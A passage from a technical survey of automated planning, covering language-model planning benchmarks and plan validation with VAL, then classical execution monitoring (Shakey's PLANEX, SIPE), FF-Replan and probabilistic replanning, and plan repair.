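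For comparison, the researchers ran three classical planners. LAMA is a standard baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu had each won a track of the 2023 competition. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. In a second round, the researchers replaced all the names with random strings.

| Program | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
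| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks comes from a few domains. It solved all 45 tasks in Spanner, where somebody collects spanners and tightens nuts, while Scorpion Maidu solved 30. In Childsnack, where a kitchen makes sandwiches for children with allergies, Gemini solved 44 of 45 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 23. Plans in both domains repeat one pattern many times. Scorpion Maidu led by 31 to 16 in Rovers and by 45 to 36 in Miconic, a lift-control domain.

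The random names test whether the models rely on familiar words. All the newer models solved fewer tasks with them, GPT-5 by about a quarter and Gemini 3.1 Pro by about 6%. But Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised a domain from its structure alone, so it could still have been drawing on memory. It consistently recognised four domains (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport) and never recognised the other four. Its total fell by seven tasks in each group, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition explained the good results, the total should have fallen more in the unrecognised domains. Memory may have helped in some cases, but it can't account for most of the score.

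The language models need far more computing resources than the classical planners, which run on one processor core and typically finish within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory, and Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the language models use orders of magnitude more energy than the planners. On the tasks with random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote far more reasoning text, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words). The study counted any valid plan as a success, but classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find a shortest plan.

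GPT-5 wrote one valid plan of 1,729 steps, which is hard to attribute to luck, so "LLMs can't plan" is now out of date as a statement about what language models can produce. The case for an outside validator still holds, because Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 tasks. When a classical planner fails, it normally runs out of time or memory and returns no plan. A language model may return an invalid plan that looks just like its valid ones, and without VAL the user would have to find the mistake by hand.

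### Acting one step at a time

A validator can reject a complete plan before any of it is carried out, but many systems built on language models choose and carry out one action at a time. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) compares the two arrangements on 50 tasks written in plain English, 40 solvable and 10 not, each with a hidden PDDL model. In the offline setting, a language model had to return a whole plan or declare the task unsolvable. In the online setting, it used tools to inspect and change the state, and one inapplicable action ended the episode.

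The four models were old by then. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from mid-2024, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite from early 2025. None is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The researchers chose them because other researchers had designed the tested prompting methods for such models. The scores are therefore a poor indication of what newer models can do, but the comparison between the two arrangements is still informative.

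Across 1,800 episodes, the best offline combination was GPT-4o with a prompt to think step by step, which solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks (78%). The best online result, also with GPT-4o, was 16 of 40 (40%). The lower online score is odd because acting online should never be harder. An agent (a model that acts through tools) can read the whole task with four queries, work out a complete plan of n actions as it would offline, carry it out and submit, using n + 5 calls in total. The limit was 20 calls or three times the length of the shortest plan, whichever was larger, and every successful offline plan would have fitted within it.

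The agents queried the state before only 7% of their actions, and inapplicable actions ended about two-thirds of the episodes on solvable tasks. The infrequent queries can't fully explain the agents' worse results, because the offline models did better without ever seeing the state. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think it more likely that the agents committed to single actions before they had a complete plan.

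Adding a critic, a second call to the same model that reviewed each action, barely changed the rate of fatal errors and used so many calls that 15% of episodes on solvable tasks ran out. The researchers recommend that a sound validator check every action before execution. The test environment already used VAL to judge each action, so the only change would be to return the verdict to the agent instead of ending the episode. It is not known whether the agents would then recover. The check would also allow an applicable action that leads to a dead end.

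The models also rarely recognised unsolvable tasks. They did so in 32 of 360 episodes (9%), and 13 of those were on a single task in which no gripper could pick anything up. They gave up on a solvable task only once in 1,440 episodes. VAL is little help in recognising unsolvable tasks, because rejecting any number of plans does not prove that no valid plan exists.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, offer a possible explanation. They gave 1,040 planning questions to open models of up to 27 billion parameters and looked for the abilities that best explained the pattern of right and wrong answers. Two abilities fitted best, in a model where the probability of a correct answer is

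p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Each θ is the model's strength in one ability, each b is the question's difficulty for that ability, and σ converts the difference between them into a number between 0 and 1. Because the two factors are multiplied, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. Questions about whether an action is applicable and what it changes depend mainly on the first ability, which improved with larger models and longer reasoning. Questions about whether a state can be reached depend mainly on the second, which hardly improved.

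Recognising that a task is unsolvable requires reasoning about reachability, so the Barcelona result is consistent with this pattern, although the two studies tested different models. The improvement in predicting what an action changes also matters for the separation of proposing from checking, because that prediction is the validator's job. If the better models are also better at it, their good plans may come partly from doing some of the validator's work themselves. That would be a reason not to treat the 245 solved tasks as evidence that a model can propose good plans without predicting what the actions do.

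### Success after invalid steps

An inapplicable action was fatal in Barcelona, but most software simply returns an error message and lets the agent try again. A test that scores only the final result does not record the mistake. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, also October 2026) measured how often every action in a run was executable. The agents it tested called software tools, for example to look up a record and then update it.

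On one benchmark, GPT-5.4 wrote a plan and then followed it without any check. It completed 94% of the tasks, but only 47% of its runs were free of invalid calls. Llama 4 Maverick succeeded in 148 of 200 runs (74%), but only 10 runs, all of them successful, were executable throughout. The harm from invalid calls depends on the tools. A rejected look-up causes only a short delay, but a sequence of calls that stops halfway may make a payment without placing the order.

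When a checker examined the plan before execution and sent it back for revision if necessary, the share of GPT-5.4's runs without an invalid call rose to 94%, and the success rate stayed at 94%. On a second benchmark, the share rose from 48% to 94%, but the success rate fell from 69% to 63%. The checker was itself a language model, so these figures don't show what a sound validator would achieve, but they suggest that a model can be a useful critic when it mostly has to check that tools exist and arguments fit.

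In simulated conversations with airline and shop customers, checking the plans did not clearly improve results. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the customers' replies made the plans out of date. If so, checking a plan once in advance has the same limit here as in robotics.

### Training on VAL's verdicts

VAL can also help improve the model that proposes plans. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues, January 2026) used VAL as a source of rewards. A small language model wrote three plans for each problem, VAL tested them, and training made the plans with above-average rewards more likely.

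| VAL's result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Valid plan | +1.0 |
| Readable plan that does not reach the goal | +0.1 |
| Unmet precondition | −0.1 |
| Syntax error or other failure | 0.0 |

Under this scheme, an unreadable answer scores higher than a readable plan with an unmet precondition. This flaw probably did little harm, because the model had already learned to write readable plans by imitating those of a classical planner. This imitation stage was necessary because an untrained model almost never earned a reward.

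After training with rewards from VAL, 78% of the model's plans were valid on new problems from the ten domains it had trained on. A version trained for longer, but only to imitate the planner, reached 83%. On 500 problems from two unfamiliar domains, every version scored 0%. These plans were mostly readable and seldom broke a precondition, but they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. The model had only 1.7 billion parameters, and Belcamino and colleagues don't claim that this gap between familiar and unfamiliar domains applies to every kind of training. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results in renamed domains that it didn't recognise suggest that much larger models can overcome it.

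A simpler method trains a model on the plans that VAL accepts. Salas (2026), in *Governance Records as Supervision*, let Qwen3-14B reason at length until it had produced 24 accepted plans for Blocksworld replanning problems, then trained the same model on them to answer without the long reasoning. Valid answers rose from 1 to 57 out of 80, and eight repetitions gave between 45 and 70. It is less clear that VAL's selection caused the improvement. When the model chose its own training plans, the first result was much worse, but the difference did not persist over eight repetitions.

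Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, leave the model unchanged and edit the prompt. A checker finds the first illegal step in a practice plan, and a program adds the correct answer for that step to the prompt. After 60 practice problems in a small two-room grid, DeepSeek V3 reached the goal without walking through walls in 89% of tests, against 45% for the best competing method. The method needs the checker only during practice, so the final plans are not guaranteed to be legal.

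### When the model also writes the PDDL

In the planning studies described so far, VAL used PDDL files written by people or generated by a program from a trusted domain. Outside a benchmark, these files have to come from somewhere, and language models are an obvious way to produce them. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models turn English descriptions into problem files for existing domains, then used the planner Fast Downward to search for plans. On PlanBench's disguised Blocksworld problems, a trained 8-billion-parameter model with Fast Downward solved 87%, while the best language model planning on its own solved 82%.

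Before training, the planner could read 76% of that small model's files but could solve fewer than 10% of the readable ones. A typical file for a delivery task listed the truck, the package and the destination correctly but left out a road between two places. Under the closed-world assumption, an unlisted road does not exist, so the truck can't leave. Training raised the solvable share to about 80%. The researchers also added a repair loop that sends the planner's error report back to the model until the file yields a plan.

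That stopping rule checks only whether the file can be solved. Suppose the user wants the box put down in room 1, but the language model writes the goal as "holding the box". The planner returns two actions, a move and a pick-up, and VAL correctly reports that the plan is valid for the file. The robot ends up in room 2 with the box in its gripper. Jiang and colleagues could detect such errors because they had a reference file for every task and compared the resulting plans, but a user with a new task has no reference file.

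The repair loop may introduce errors. Suppose planning fails because a road is missing from the file. If the model forgot the road, adding it is the right repair, but if the road is closed, the file was correct and the task is unsolvable. The planner reports the same failure in both cases, so a model told to make the file solvable would probably add the road either way. The benchmark would not reveal this error because it includes only solvable tasks.

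Validation is less reliable if one language model writes both the plan and the action model, because it may make the same mistake in both. For example, if the pick-up action in the action model doesn't make "gripper empty" false, the validator will accept a plan that picks up two boxes in a row. Further rounds of feedback will not remove the error, because the validator cannot detect it.

Kambhampati and colleagues would let language models draft action models, but want people to review and correct them before planning starts. This is practical for a domain file, since one careful review of the pick-up action covers every box the robot fetches. The initial facts and the goal differ for every task, so someone would have to check them each time, and they couldn't tell from the file whether a particular road is open today.

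## Shakey and the first execution monitor

An execution monitor checks facts such as whether a particular road is open today. The first well-known one was PLANEX, which ran on Shakey, a mobile robot that the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) developed between 1966 and 1972. *Report on State of the Art in Logic-Based Execution Monitoring* (Erdem, Eiter and Faber, 2004) calls PLANEX the earliest major treatment of execution monitoring.

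Shakey was a wheeled vehicle with a television camera, a range-finder, touch sensors and a bar for pushing boxes. A large computer controlled it by radio. By 1972 its world consisted of seven rooms, eight doors and several boxes about two feet high. Project reports reprinted in *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) describe how the researchers prepared the surroundings for the camera. The objects were plain blocks and wedges with red, grey or white surfaces. The red surfaces were originally black for contrast, but the researchers repainted them because the range-finder relied on reflected light. Light-coloured walls and floors and evenly spaced ceiling lamps removed nearly all shadows, and the researchers chose floor tiles without visible markings.

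Ready-made routines such as "push" and "go to" moved the robot and corrected some errors themselves. STRIPS combined these routines into plans, and PLANEX carried out the plans. In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) remark that replanning after every action would eliminate many execution problems, but this was too slow. STRIPS took about two minutes to find a four-action plan and more than twelve to find a seven-action one. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson therefore wanted a program that could skip steps that had become unnecessary, repeat steps that had failed, and call STRIPS only when neither was enough.

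### The triangle table

To do this, PLANEX needs the purpose of each action, which it gets from a triangle table. In the table for the box-fetching plan, each row lists the facts that one action needs, and the columns show where those facts come from.

| Needed by | Start | 1. Move to room 2 | 2. Pick up | 3. Move to room 1 | 4. Put down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Move to room 2 | robot in room 1 | | | | |
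| 2. Pick up | box in room 2, gripper empty | robot in room 2 | | | |
| 3. Move to room 1 | – | robot in room 2 | – | | |
| 4. Put down | – | – | holding the box | robot in room 1 | |
| Goal (row 5) | – | – | – | – | box in room 1 |

The pick-up, for example, requires three facts to be true. Two were true at the start, and the first move makes the third true. The upper right of the table is empty because no action can depend on a later one. "Robot in room 2" disappears from its column after row 3 because action 3 deletes it.

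Fikes and colleagues' example has only two actions because Shakey had no gripper and pushed the box through the door. Their tables also contain facts that an action adds but nothing later needs, so the needed facts are marked. The table above omits the unneeded facts, as do the tables in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971).

Before the robot performs action 3, the facts in row 3 must be true, and so must any fact in a later row that neither action 3 nor action 4 will supply. These facts all lie in the rectangle formed by rows 3 to 5 and the columns from "Start" to action 2. They are "robot in room 2" and "holding the box", and together they form kernel 3. The other kernels come from the table in the same way.

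| Kernel | Facts that must be true | What PLANEX does |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | box in room 1 | stops, because the goal is reached |
| 4 | holding the box, robot in room 1 | puts down the box |
| 3 | holding the box, robot in room 2 | moves to room 1 |
| 2 | robot in room 2, box in room 2, gripper empty | picks up the box |
| 1 | robot in room 1, box in room 2, gripper empty | moves to room 2 |

Before every action, PLANEX tests the kernels from the highest number down and acts on the first one that is true. If everything goes well, the robot performs the four actions in order. If the box slips out of the gripper during the pick-up, kernel 2 is still true and the robot tries again. If somebody hands the robot the box before it has left room 1, kernel 4 is true and the robot skips three actions. If somebody hands it a parcel instead, "gripper empty" is false, no kernel is true, and PLANEX calls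 STRIPS before the robot performs any action.

PLANEX makes these choices without remembering which action it performed last. This is convenient, but Fritz (2005) points out in *Execution Monitoring* that PLANEX may repeat an action forever if the action model is wrong. If the gripper were broken, for example, kernel 2 would be true after every failed attempt. Fikes and colleagues wanted the system to learn from an action that consistently failed, for instance by removing the missing effect from the action's description, but they had no algorithm for this.

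### PLANEX at work

Fikes described an expected run in which Shakey was to push three boxes together. The robot's stored description of the world contained three errors: it put box 1 in the wrong place, left out another box and showed a closed door as open. On its way to box 1, the robot would bump into the unknown box, add it to the description and try again. It would then find that box 1 was already next to box 2, so PLANEX would skip the first push. At the closed door, no kernel would be true.

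In an early form of plan repair, PLANEX would then give STRIPS each kernel as a possible goal. Reaching any kernel is enough, because the rest of the old plan works from there. In the scenario, STRIPS finds a detour through two other doors that brings the robot and box 3 to the point where only the last push remains.

In one run, Shakey was crossing one room to reach another when it found a box blocking the second door. PLANEX sent it through a fourth room instead, without calling STRIPS. PLANEX could do this because its table contained a generalised plan, with variables in place of particular doors and rooms. It looked for other values of these variables that made a kernel true, and found a different route of the same form.

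### The rule behind kernels

The kernels can also be computed without drawing a table, by working backwards from the goal. Let G be the facts that must be true after action a, and let Pre(a) be the preconditions of a. The facts that must be true before a are

G′ = (G − Add(a)) ∪ Pre(a)

provided that a deletes nothing in G. The action will supply the facts in Add(a), so they need not be true yet, while its preconditions must be. This calculation is called regression. For the last action of the box plan, G is "box in room 1". Putting down the box adds that fact and requires "holding the box" and "robot in room 1", which gives kernel 4. Repeating the calculation for actions 3, 2 and 1 gives the other kernels. If an action deletes a fact in G and doesn't add it back, no earlier state can make that ending of the plan work. This cannot happen in a valid plan.

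Fikes had already given this backward rule in 1971, and Fritz later identified it as regression. In *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution*, Fritz and McIlraith (2007) then proved that such a monitor always chooses the latest action from which the rest of the plan is valid, if there is one.

The lazy procedure that Ghallab and colleagues describe makes nearly the same check by simulating the remaining actions from each observed state. Regression happens once, before execution, so that only a comparison of facts is needed during execution. SRI's model used about 160 formulas for a typical state of Shakey's world, but PLANEX could ignore any that the rest of the plan did not depend on. In the box example, no kernel contains more than three facts.

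### Changes that no kernel contains

Because PLANEX checks only the facts in its kernels, it does not react to some kinds of harm. Suppose the model includes the fact "vase intact" and the robot knocks over the vase on its way into room 2. Even if the camera detects the pieces and the robot updates its description correctly, PLANEX continues as before because no kernel contains the vase. Adding more facts to the action model would not help unless the goal or some action depended on them.

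PLANEX can also fail to detect a better plan. It can skip steps of its own plan, but if the robot is taking a long route and someone opens a door to a more direct one, the kernels for the long route remain true and the robot stays on it.

Wrong sensor readings are harder to deal with because PLANEX tests the kernels against the robot's stored description. If the vision program mistakes another box for the right one and records "box in room 1", kernel 5 is true and PLANEX stops with the job undone. In the three-box scenario, the robot detects that box 1 is not in its recorded place only when it arrives there and touches nothing. The "go to" routine, rather than PLANEX, then takes a picture and corrects the description. The monitor therefore worked partly because the blocks were painted and the lighting was even.

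### SIPE and the repair of plans

SRI's later planner SIPE (System for Interactive Planning and Execution Monitoring) did more than test whether a plan could continue after an unexpected event. *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1984) describes the process. A person typed in the unexpected fact, and SIPE added an imaginary action called "Mother Nature" as its cause. SIPE then worked out what else would change and looked for six kinds of problem in the plan.

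| Problem | SIPE's usual response |
|---|---|
| The last action did not achieve its purpose | Add the purpose as a new goal |
| A fact that must stay true for a later step has become false | Try another object for which it is true, or else restore the fact |
| An action uses an unknown value, such as a location | Insert a test of whether the value is known |
| A fact that the planner expected to be true later will be false | Make it true |
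| The condition for using a chosen method will be false | Try another object, or else remove that part of the plan and reach its goal another way |
| Parallel branches will end without all the required results | Add the missing results as goals |

In one example, SIPE had to put block A on block C and any blue block on any red block. It planned to use a red block called R2, but while it was moving A, the user reported that block D had appeared on top of R2. SIPE chose the other red block, R1, and kept the rest of the plan. When R1 could not be used, SIPE made "R2 is clear" a goal, and the planner inserted an action that moved D to the table.

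SIPE accepted a substitute object only if it caused no new problems elsewhere in the plan. This was more careful than PLANEX, but it still considered only harm to the plan. SIPE also treated the reported facts as correct and assumed that nothing had gone wrong beyond what it could deduce from them. Wilkins acknowledged that turning camera images into such facts was a crucial unsolved problem for controlling a robot. Like PLANEX, SIPE did not check whether an error kept recurring after the same repair.

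### Monitoring whether a plan is still the best

Fritz and McIlraith addressed the problem of missed opportunities. They had worked on robot football, where the robots observe the field about ten times a second and cannot make a new plan each time. Their monitor stores the conditions under which the chosen plan works and information about the alternatives the planner considered.

The planner uses A* search, which always extends the partial plan with the lowest estimated total cost. The estimate is the cost so far plus a heuristic that never overestimates the remaining cost. When the search ends, the planner keeps the list of alternatives it did not pursue. For each step of the chosen plan, it uses regression to derive and store the conditions under which each alternative is possible and a formula for that alternative's estimated cost. If the world changes, the monitor recalculates only the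 formulas that contain a changed fact or number. It triggers replanning if a possible alternative now has a lower estimate than the plan.

Suppose a buyer can choose between two markets, one where a round trip costs 10 and each item costs 5, and another where the trip costs 22 and each item costs 3. The total for r items is 10 + 5r at the first market and 22 + 3r at the second. An order of 4 items costs 30 at the first and 34 at the second, so the planner chooses the first. If the order rises to 7 before the buyer leaves, the totals become 45 and 43, and the monitor triggers replanning. PLANEX would have kept the old plan, because it still delivers the goods.

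The test always detects when a plan is no longer optimal according to the model, but it may also trigger replanning when the old plan is still the best. This is because an alternative with a low estimate may turn out to be worse than estimated, or may not reach the goal at all, and finding out would require more search.

Fritz and McIlraith tested the monitor on 2,574 simulated changes to shopping problems of this kind. It confirmed the plan as optimal in 1,785 cases and found it invalid in 105. It triggered replanning in the other 684, and in 340 of these the planner produced a plan no better than the old one. The monitor was on average 209 times as fast as replanning and was slower in only 8 cases. Much of that average speedup probably comes from the 545 cases in which the change affected nothing relevant and the monitor had almost nothing to calculate.

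*Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (2019) describes a looser method. The method estimates the distance to the goal after each observed action, so it can identify only actions that are probably not part of an optimal plan.

A monitor that tracks costs could also help with the broken vase, but only if the modeller had thought of the vase beforehand and assigned a cost to breaking it. The monitor also takes the estimate of the current state as given, so it does nothing about wrong sensor readings.

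### What PLANEX took from STRIPS

Facts in Shakey's world were logical formulas, so PLANEX had to call a theorem prover to test a kernel. It therefore searched for proofs, though never for a plan. Because proving was slow, Fikes arranged the tests so that PLANEX would check no table entry twice in one scan. If one entry failed, PLANEX could rule out every kernel containing it.

The kernels came from information that STRIPS already had from building the plan. Along with the list of actions, STRIPS passed on the facts that each action added and the facts it had used to prove each precondition and the goal. These facts reflected only the proof that STRIPS found. Suppose an action requires either an open door or a key, and the proof used the open door. If the door closes while the robot has the key, the kernel is false, and PLANEX may call for a new plan although the old one still works. Regressing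 the whole condition, including the "or", avoids this.

Regression also makes the monitor less dependent on the planner. Any program with the action model, the goal and a valid plan can compute the kernels, so Fritz and McIlraith could propose the method for planners that search forward and keep no such proofs. It would work equally well for a plan from a language model, though the monitor would still inherit every error in the action model.

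The more ambitious monitors are harder to detach from the planner because they need information that a bare list of actions doesn't contain. SIPE's repairs rely on a record of which goal each part of the plan serves, and the optimality monitor needs the alternatives left over from the search. Wilkins regarded building the replanner into SIPE as an advantage, because it could use the planner's own methods to find and solve problems. SRI had begun to move away from a strict division between planning and execution soon after Shakey. *A Hierarchical Robot Planning and Execution System* (Nilsson, 1973) described a program that deliberately mixed the two, although it would have needed major additions before it could control a real robot.

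## FF-Replan and the limits of replanning

PLANEX called STRIPS for a new plan only as a last resort, because STRIPS took about two minutes to make even a four-action plan. By 2004 planners were fast enough to replan whenever an action had an unexpected result, and FF-Replan, a program from Purdue University, did so. It won the first planning competition for actions with uncertain effects, although the competition was meant to test reasoning about probabilities and FF-Replan ignored them.

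That competition used PPDDL, an extension of PDDL in which an action can have several outcomes, each with a probability. *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition* (Younes, Littman and colleagues, 2005) describes how a server simulated the world. The server sent the planner the current state, the planner replied with one action, and the server picked one of the action's outcomes at random and sent back the new state. Each planner had 15 minutes to complete 30 runs of a problem. Most entrants treated the problems as Markov decision processes, in which an action leads to each possible next state with a known probability. A solution to such a problem is a policy, which gives an action for every state that may arise, instead of a single sequence of actions.

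### Removing the uncertainty

FF-Replan first replaced actions that have uncertain outcomes with deterministic ones, a step known as determinization. Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007) describe two ways of doing this. Suppose a robot arm drops the block in a quarter of its attempts to pick one up. The first method keeps only the most likely outcome, so picking up always works in the simplified model. The second turns each outcome into a separate action, here "pick up" and "pick up and drop", and lets the planner choose between them. If the plan contains either version, the program sends the server the ordinary pick-up action.

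The rest is a short loop around FF, a fast classical planner:

```
model = determinize(domain)            # once, before acting
table = {}                             # predicted state -> action
s = initial state
while s is not a goal state:
    if s is not in table:
        plan = FF(model, s, goal)
        if there is no plan: stop
        simulate plan in model; store each state and its action in table
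    perform table[s]
    s = observed state
```

FF-Replan's execution monitor is the line of the algorithm that looks up the observed state in the table. It compares whole states, so it may trigger replanning even when an unexpected difference doesn't affect the old plan. PLANEX's kernels were designed to prevent this. FF is fast enough that the unnecessary replanning seldom matters.

The version of FF-Replan that won in 2004 kept only the most likely outcome of each action. This can make a solvable problem unsolvable, as it did in Zeno Travel, where planes carry passengers between cities. Each attempt to complete boarding succeeds with probability 1/20, so the most likely outcome is that nothing happens, and in the simplified model nobody ever boards. FF-Replan failed in all 30 runs. Yoon and colleagues later tried the version with a separate action for each outcome, and it succeeded in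 all 30.

### Where FF-Replan won and lost

Of the competition's 20 problems, 14 came from Blocksworld or Boxworld, a delivery domain in which trucks sometimes end up in the wrong city. Recovering from a dropped block or a misrouted truck takes only a few extra actions, and FF-Replan won the competition because of its results on these problems. On the other six, some of which the organisers had designed to defeat replanning, it finished behind four other planners.

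Three of those six problems contain dead ends. In Exploding Blocksworld, putting a block down may destroy whatever is underneath. In Tireworld, a flat tyre ends the journey unless the car is carrying a spare. In Towers of Hanoise, a noisy version of the Towers of Hanoi, the program may lose a disc permanently. The table gives the number of successes in 30 runs. The second column gives the number expected from the best possible policy, based on the probabilities that Younes and colleagues calculated.

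| Problem | Best policy | FF-Replan, likeliest outcome | FF-Replan, every outcome | Best other planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding Blocksworld | 15 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Tireworld | 17 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Towers of Hanoise | 19 | 0 | 11 | 17 |

The Tireworld row leaves out one planner that benefited from a fault in the server, and most of the other planners never attempted Exploding Blocksworld.

Two of FF-Replan's scores are almost exactly what one would expect from a program that looks for the plan with the fewest actions. The shortest route in Tireworld has nine legs, each with a 0.15 chance of a flat, so a car without a spare arrives with probability 0.85⁹ ≈ 0.23, or about 7 times in 30. In Towers of Hanoise, moving two discs at a time saves moves but is risky until the biggest disc is in place. A program that always moves two at a time succeeds with probability 0.37, or about 11 times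 in 30.

FF-Replan did not enter the next competition, in 2006, but Yoon and colleagues ran it on the same 135 problems. It beat the official winner in eight of nine domains, including four of the five with dead ends. They say it did well because the rival methods could not handle large problems and because many of the problems with dead ends needed little care. In the new Tireworld, many problems did not require a careful choice of route, and FF-Replan was apparently lucky on some of the others.

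### Two roads

Little and Thiébaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, set out the conditions under which the lost probabilities matter, and call problems that meet them "probabilistically interesting". The blog post *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018) summarises these conditions informally. There must be several ways to reach the goal, and the planner's choices must affect which one it follows. There must also be a dead end that is avoidable, but not trivially so. This means that at some point two actions can both still lead to the goal, but one carries a higher risk of the dead end. If the riskier action had no chance of success, even a replanner would avoid it.

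A car trip meets all these conditions. The short road to town has three legs, and on each leg the car has a 0.5 chance of a flat tyre, which strands it. The long road has five legs with the same risk, but every stop has a spare tyre, so a flat only delays the car. The car reaches the town with probability 0.5³ = 1/8 on the short road and with certainty on the long one.

Suppose that determinization keeps the outcome "no flat". (The two outcomes are equally likely when the risk of a flat is exactly 0.5, but "no flat" is more likely at any lower risk.) The short road then takes three actions and the long road five, so the planner chooses the short one. Turning each outcome into a separate action doesn't help, because the planner can then pick "drive without a flat" three times in a row, as if the driver could decide whether the tyre bursts.

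Little and Thiébaux also considered a version that uses the probabilities. It again turns each outcome into an action, but gives that action a cost of −ln p, where p is the outcome's probability. Adding these costs is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the plan with the lowest total cost follows the most likely single course of events. This works in their example of a person on a roof whose ladder has fallen. Climbing down without the ladder carries a 40% chance of a fatal fall, while calling for help always gets the ladder put back. The simpler methods choose the climb because it takes fewer actions. With the new costs, a successful climb has a cost of −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51 and the route with the ladder has a cost of 0, so the planner chooses to call for help.

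On the two roads, though, even this version makes the wrong choice:

| | Short road | Long road |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of reaching the town | 1/8 | 1 |
| Number of actions if no tyre bursts | 3 | 5 |
| Probability of the likeliest single course of events | 1/8 | 1/32 |
| Its cost, −ln p | 2.08 | 3.47 |

The long road has 32 possible sequences of flats and safe legs. All of them end in the town, but the method compares individual sequences without adding up their probabilities.

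Execution monitoring can't help the car once it has a flat on the short road. The monitor detects the flat immediately and the program calls FF, which correctly finds no plan. VAL would also have accepted the original plan beforehand if it had used the simplified model, in which three drives lead to the town. A checker that kept the original probabilities could have found the problem by simulating the three-leg plan many times and counting the failures. But it would then have to return the plan to a planner that doesn't represent risk and would need further instruction to choose a different one.

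### Sampling futures before acting

Hindsight optimization brings the probabilities into the choice of action while still using a classical planner. Yoon and colleagues outline the following version:

1. Draw a random number for each future time step, up to some limit.
2. Let each number fix the outcome of whatever action the planner chooses for that step. This gives a problem without uncertainty.
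3. Solve that problem and record the first action of the plan.
4. Repeat with new random numbers, then perform the action recorded most often.

In the car example, the short road is passable in one in eight sampled futures. With 30 samples, the planner would choose the short road in about 4 and the long road in about 26, so the car would take the long road.

Sampling takes more computing time than replanning. The first decision requires 30 calls to the planner instead of one, and the program samples again in every new state, so five legs require at least 150 calls. A replanner makes only one call if nothing unexpected happens. Later researchers reduced the computing time by skipping unpromising actions and reusing plans from earlier samples.

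The method is still too optimistic, because the planner is given the outcomes of each sampled future in advance. For example, a third road might be shorter than the long one but end in a fork. Just after the driver chooses a branch, a landslide blocks one of the two at random, and the car can't turn back. In every sample, the planner is told where the landslide will fall and takes the other branch, so the road appears completely safe, even though a real driver would get through only half the time.

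A simpler remedy is policy rollout. For each available action, the program simulates taking that action and then following FF-Replan until it reaches the goal or a time limit. It repeats this many times and compares the average results. This tests how FF-Replan itself behaves, including its tendency to take the short road, without assuming that the driver knows about the landslide in advance. A prototype did significantly better than plain FF-Replan on the Exploding Blocksworld problems of 2006. Like hindsight optimization, policy rollout requires a list of possible outcomes and estimates of their probabilities.

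### Repairing the old plan or making a new one

FF-Replan discards its plan after a surprise and plans again from the current state, even if most of the old plan is still good. Nebel and Koehler (1995) showed in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* that reusing an old plan has no guaranteed advantage in the worst case. An informal argument for this is that any planning problem can be presented as a repair problem by supplying a useless old plan, so a repair method that was always faster would also be a faster way to plan from scratch. Repair can even be harder than planning if it has to be "conservative", which means keeping as much of the old plan as possible, because the program must then find a plan that works and also establish that no other working plan keeps more.

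A worst-case result is weak evidence about ordinary disruptions. *Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) adapted the planner LPG to start from the old plan. In experiments, this produced plans closer to the original than replanning did, and could also be faster. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025), a study of hierarchical planners, still cites this result as the case for repair.

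Their measure of the difference between an old plan π and a new plan π′ is

D(π, π′) = |π \ π′| + |π′ \ π|

that is, the number of actions only in the old plan plus the number only in the new one, counting repetitions and ignoring order. Saetti and Scala (2025), in *Optimally stable plan repair*, give an example in which an agent on a grid has a seven-move plan to fetch a key and finds a wall in its way after the first move. The quickest new route takes six moves but shares only the last with the old plan, so its distance is 6 + 5 = 11. Another route goes back and around the wall and then follows the last four moves of the old plan. Its distance is only 3 + 4 = 7, but it takes eight moves.

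The shorter route may be a reasonable choice, but Saetti and Scala argue for the longer one because people may have already put considerable effort into checking the old plan, and a similar plan leaves them less to recheck. The saving is real only if they also look beyond the changed steps, since a detour may use up fuel that an unchanged step needs later. A validator that simulates the whole plan would detect this, but a person who reads only the new steps could easily miss it.

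Saetti and Scala find the closest plan by converting the repair problem into an ordinary planning problem. Reusing an action from the old plan has cost 0, and adding a new action or dropping an old one has cost 1, so any planner that minimises cost also minimises the distance from the old plan. They tested this on problems from the 2018 competition after changing each initial state by applying one, two or five random actions.

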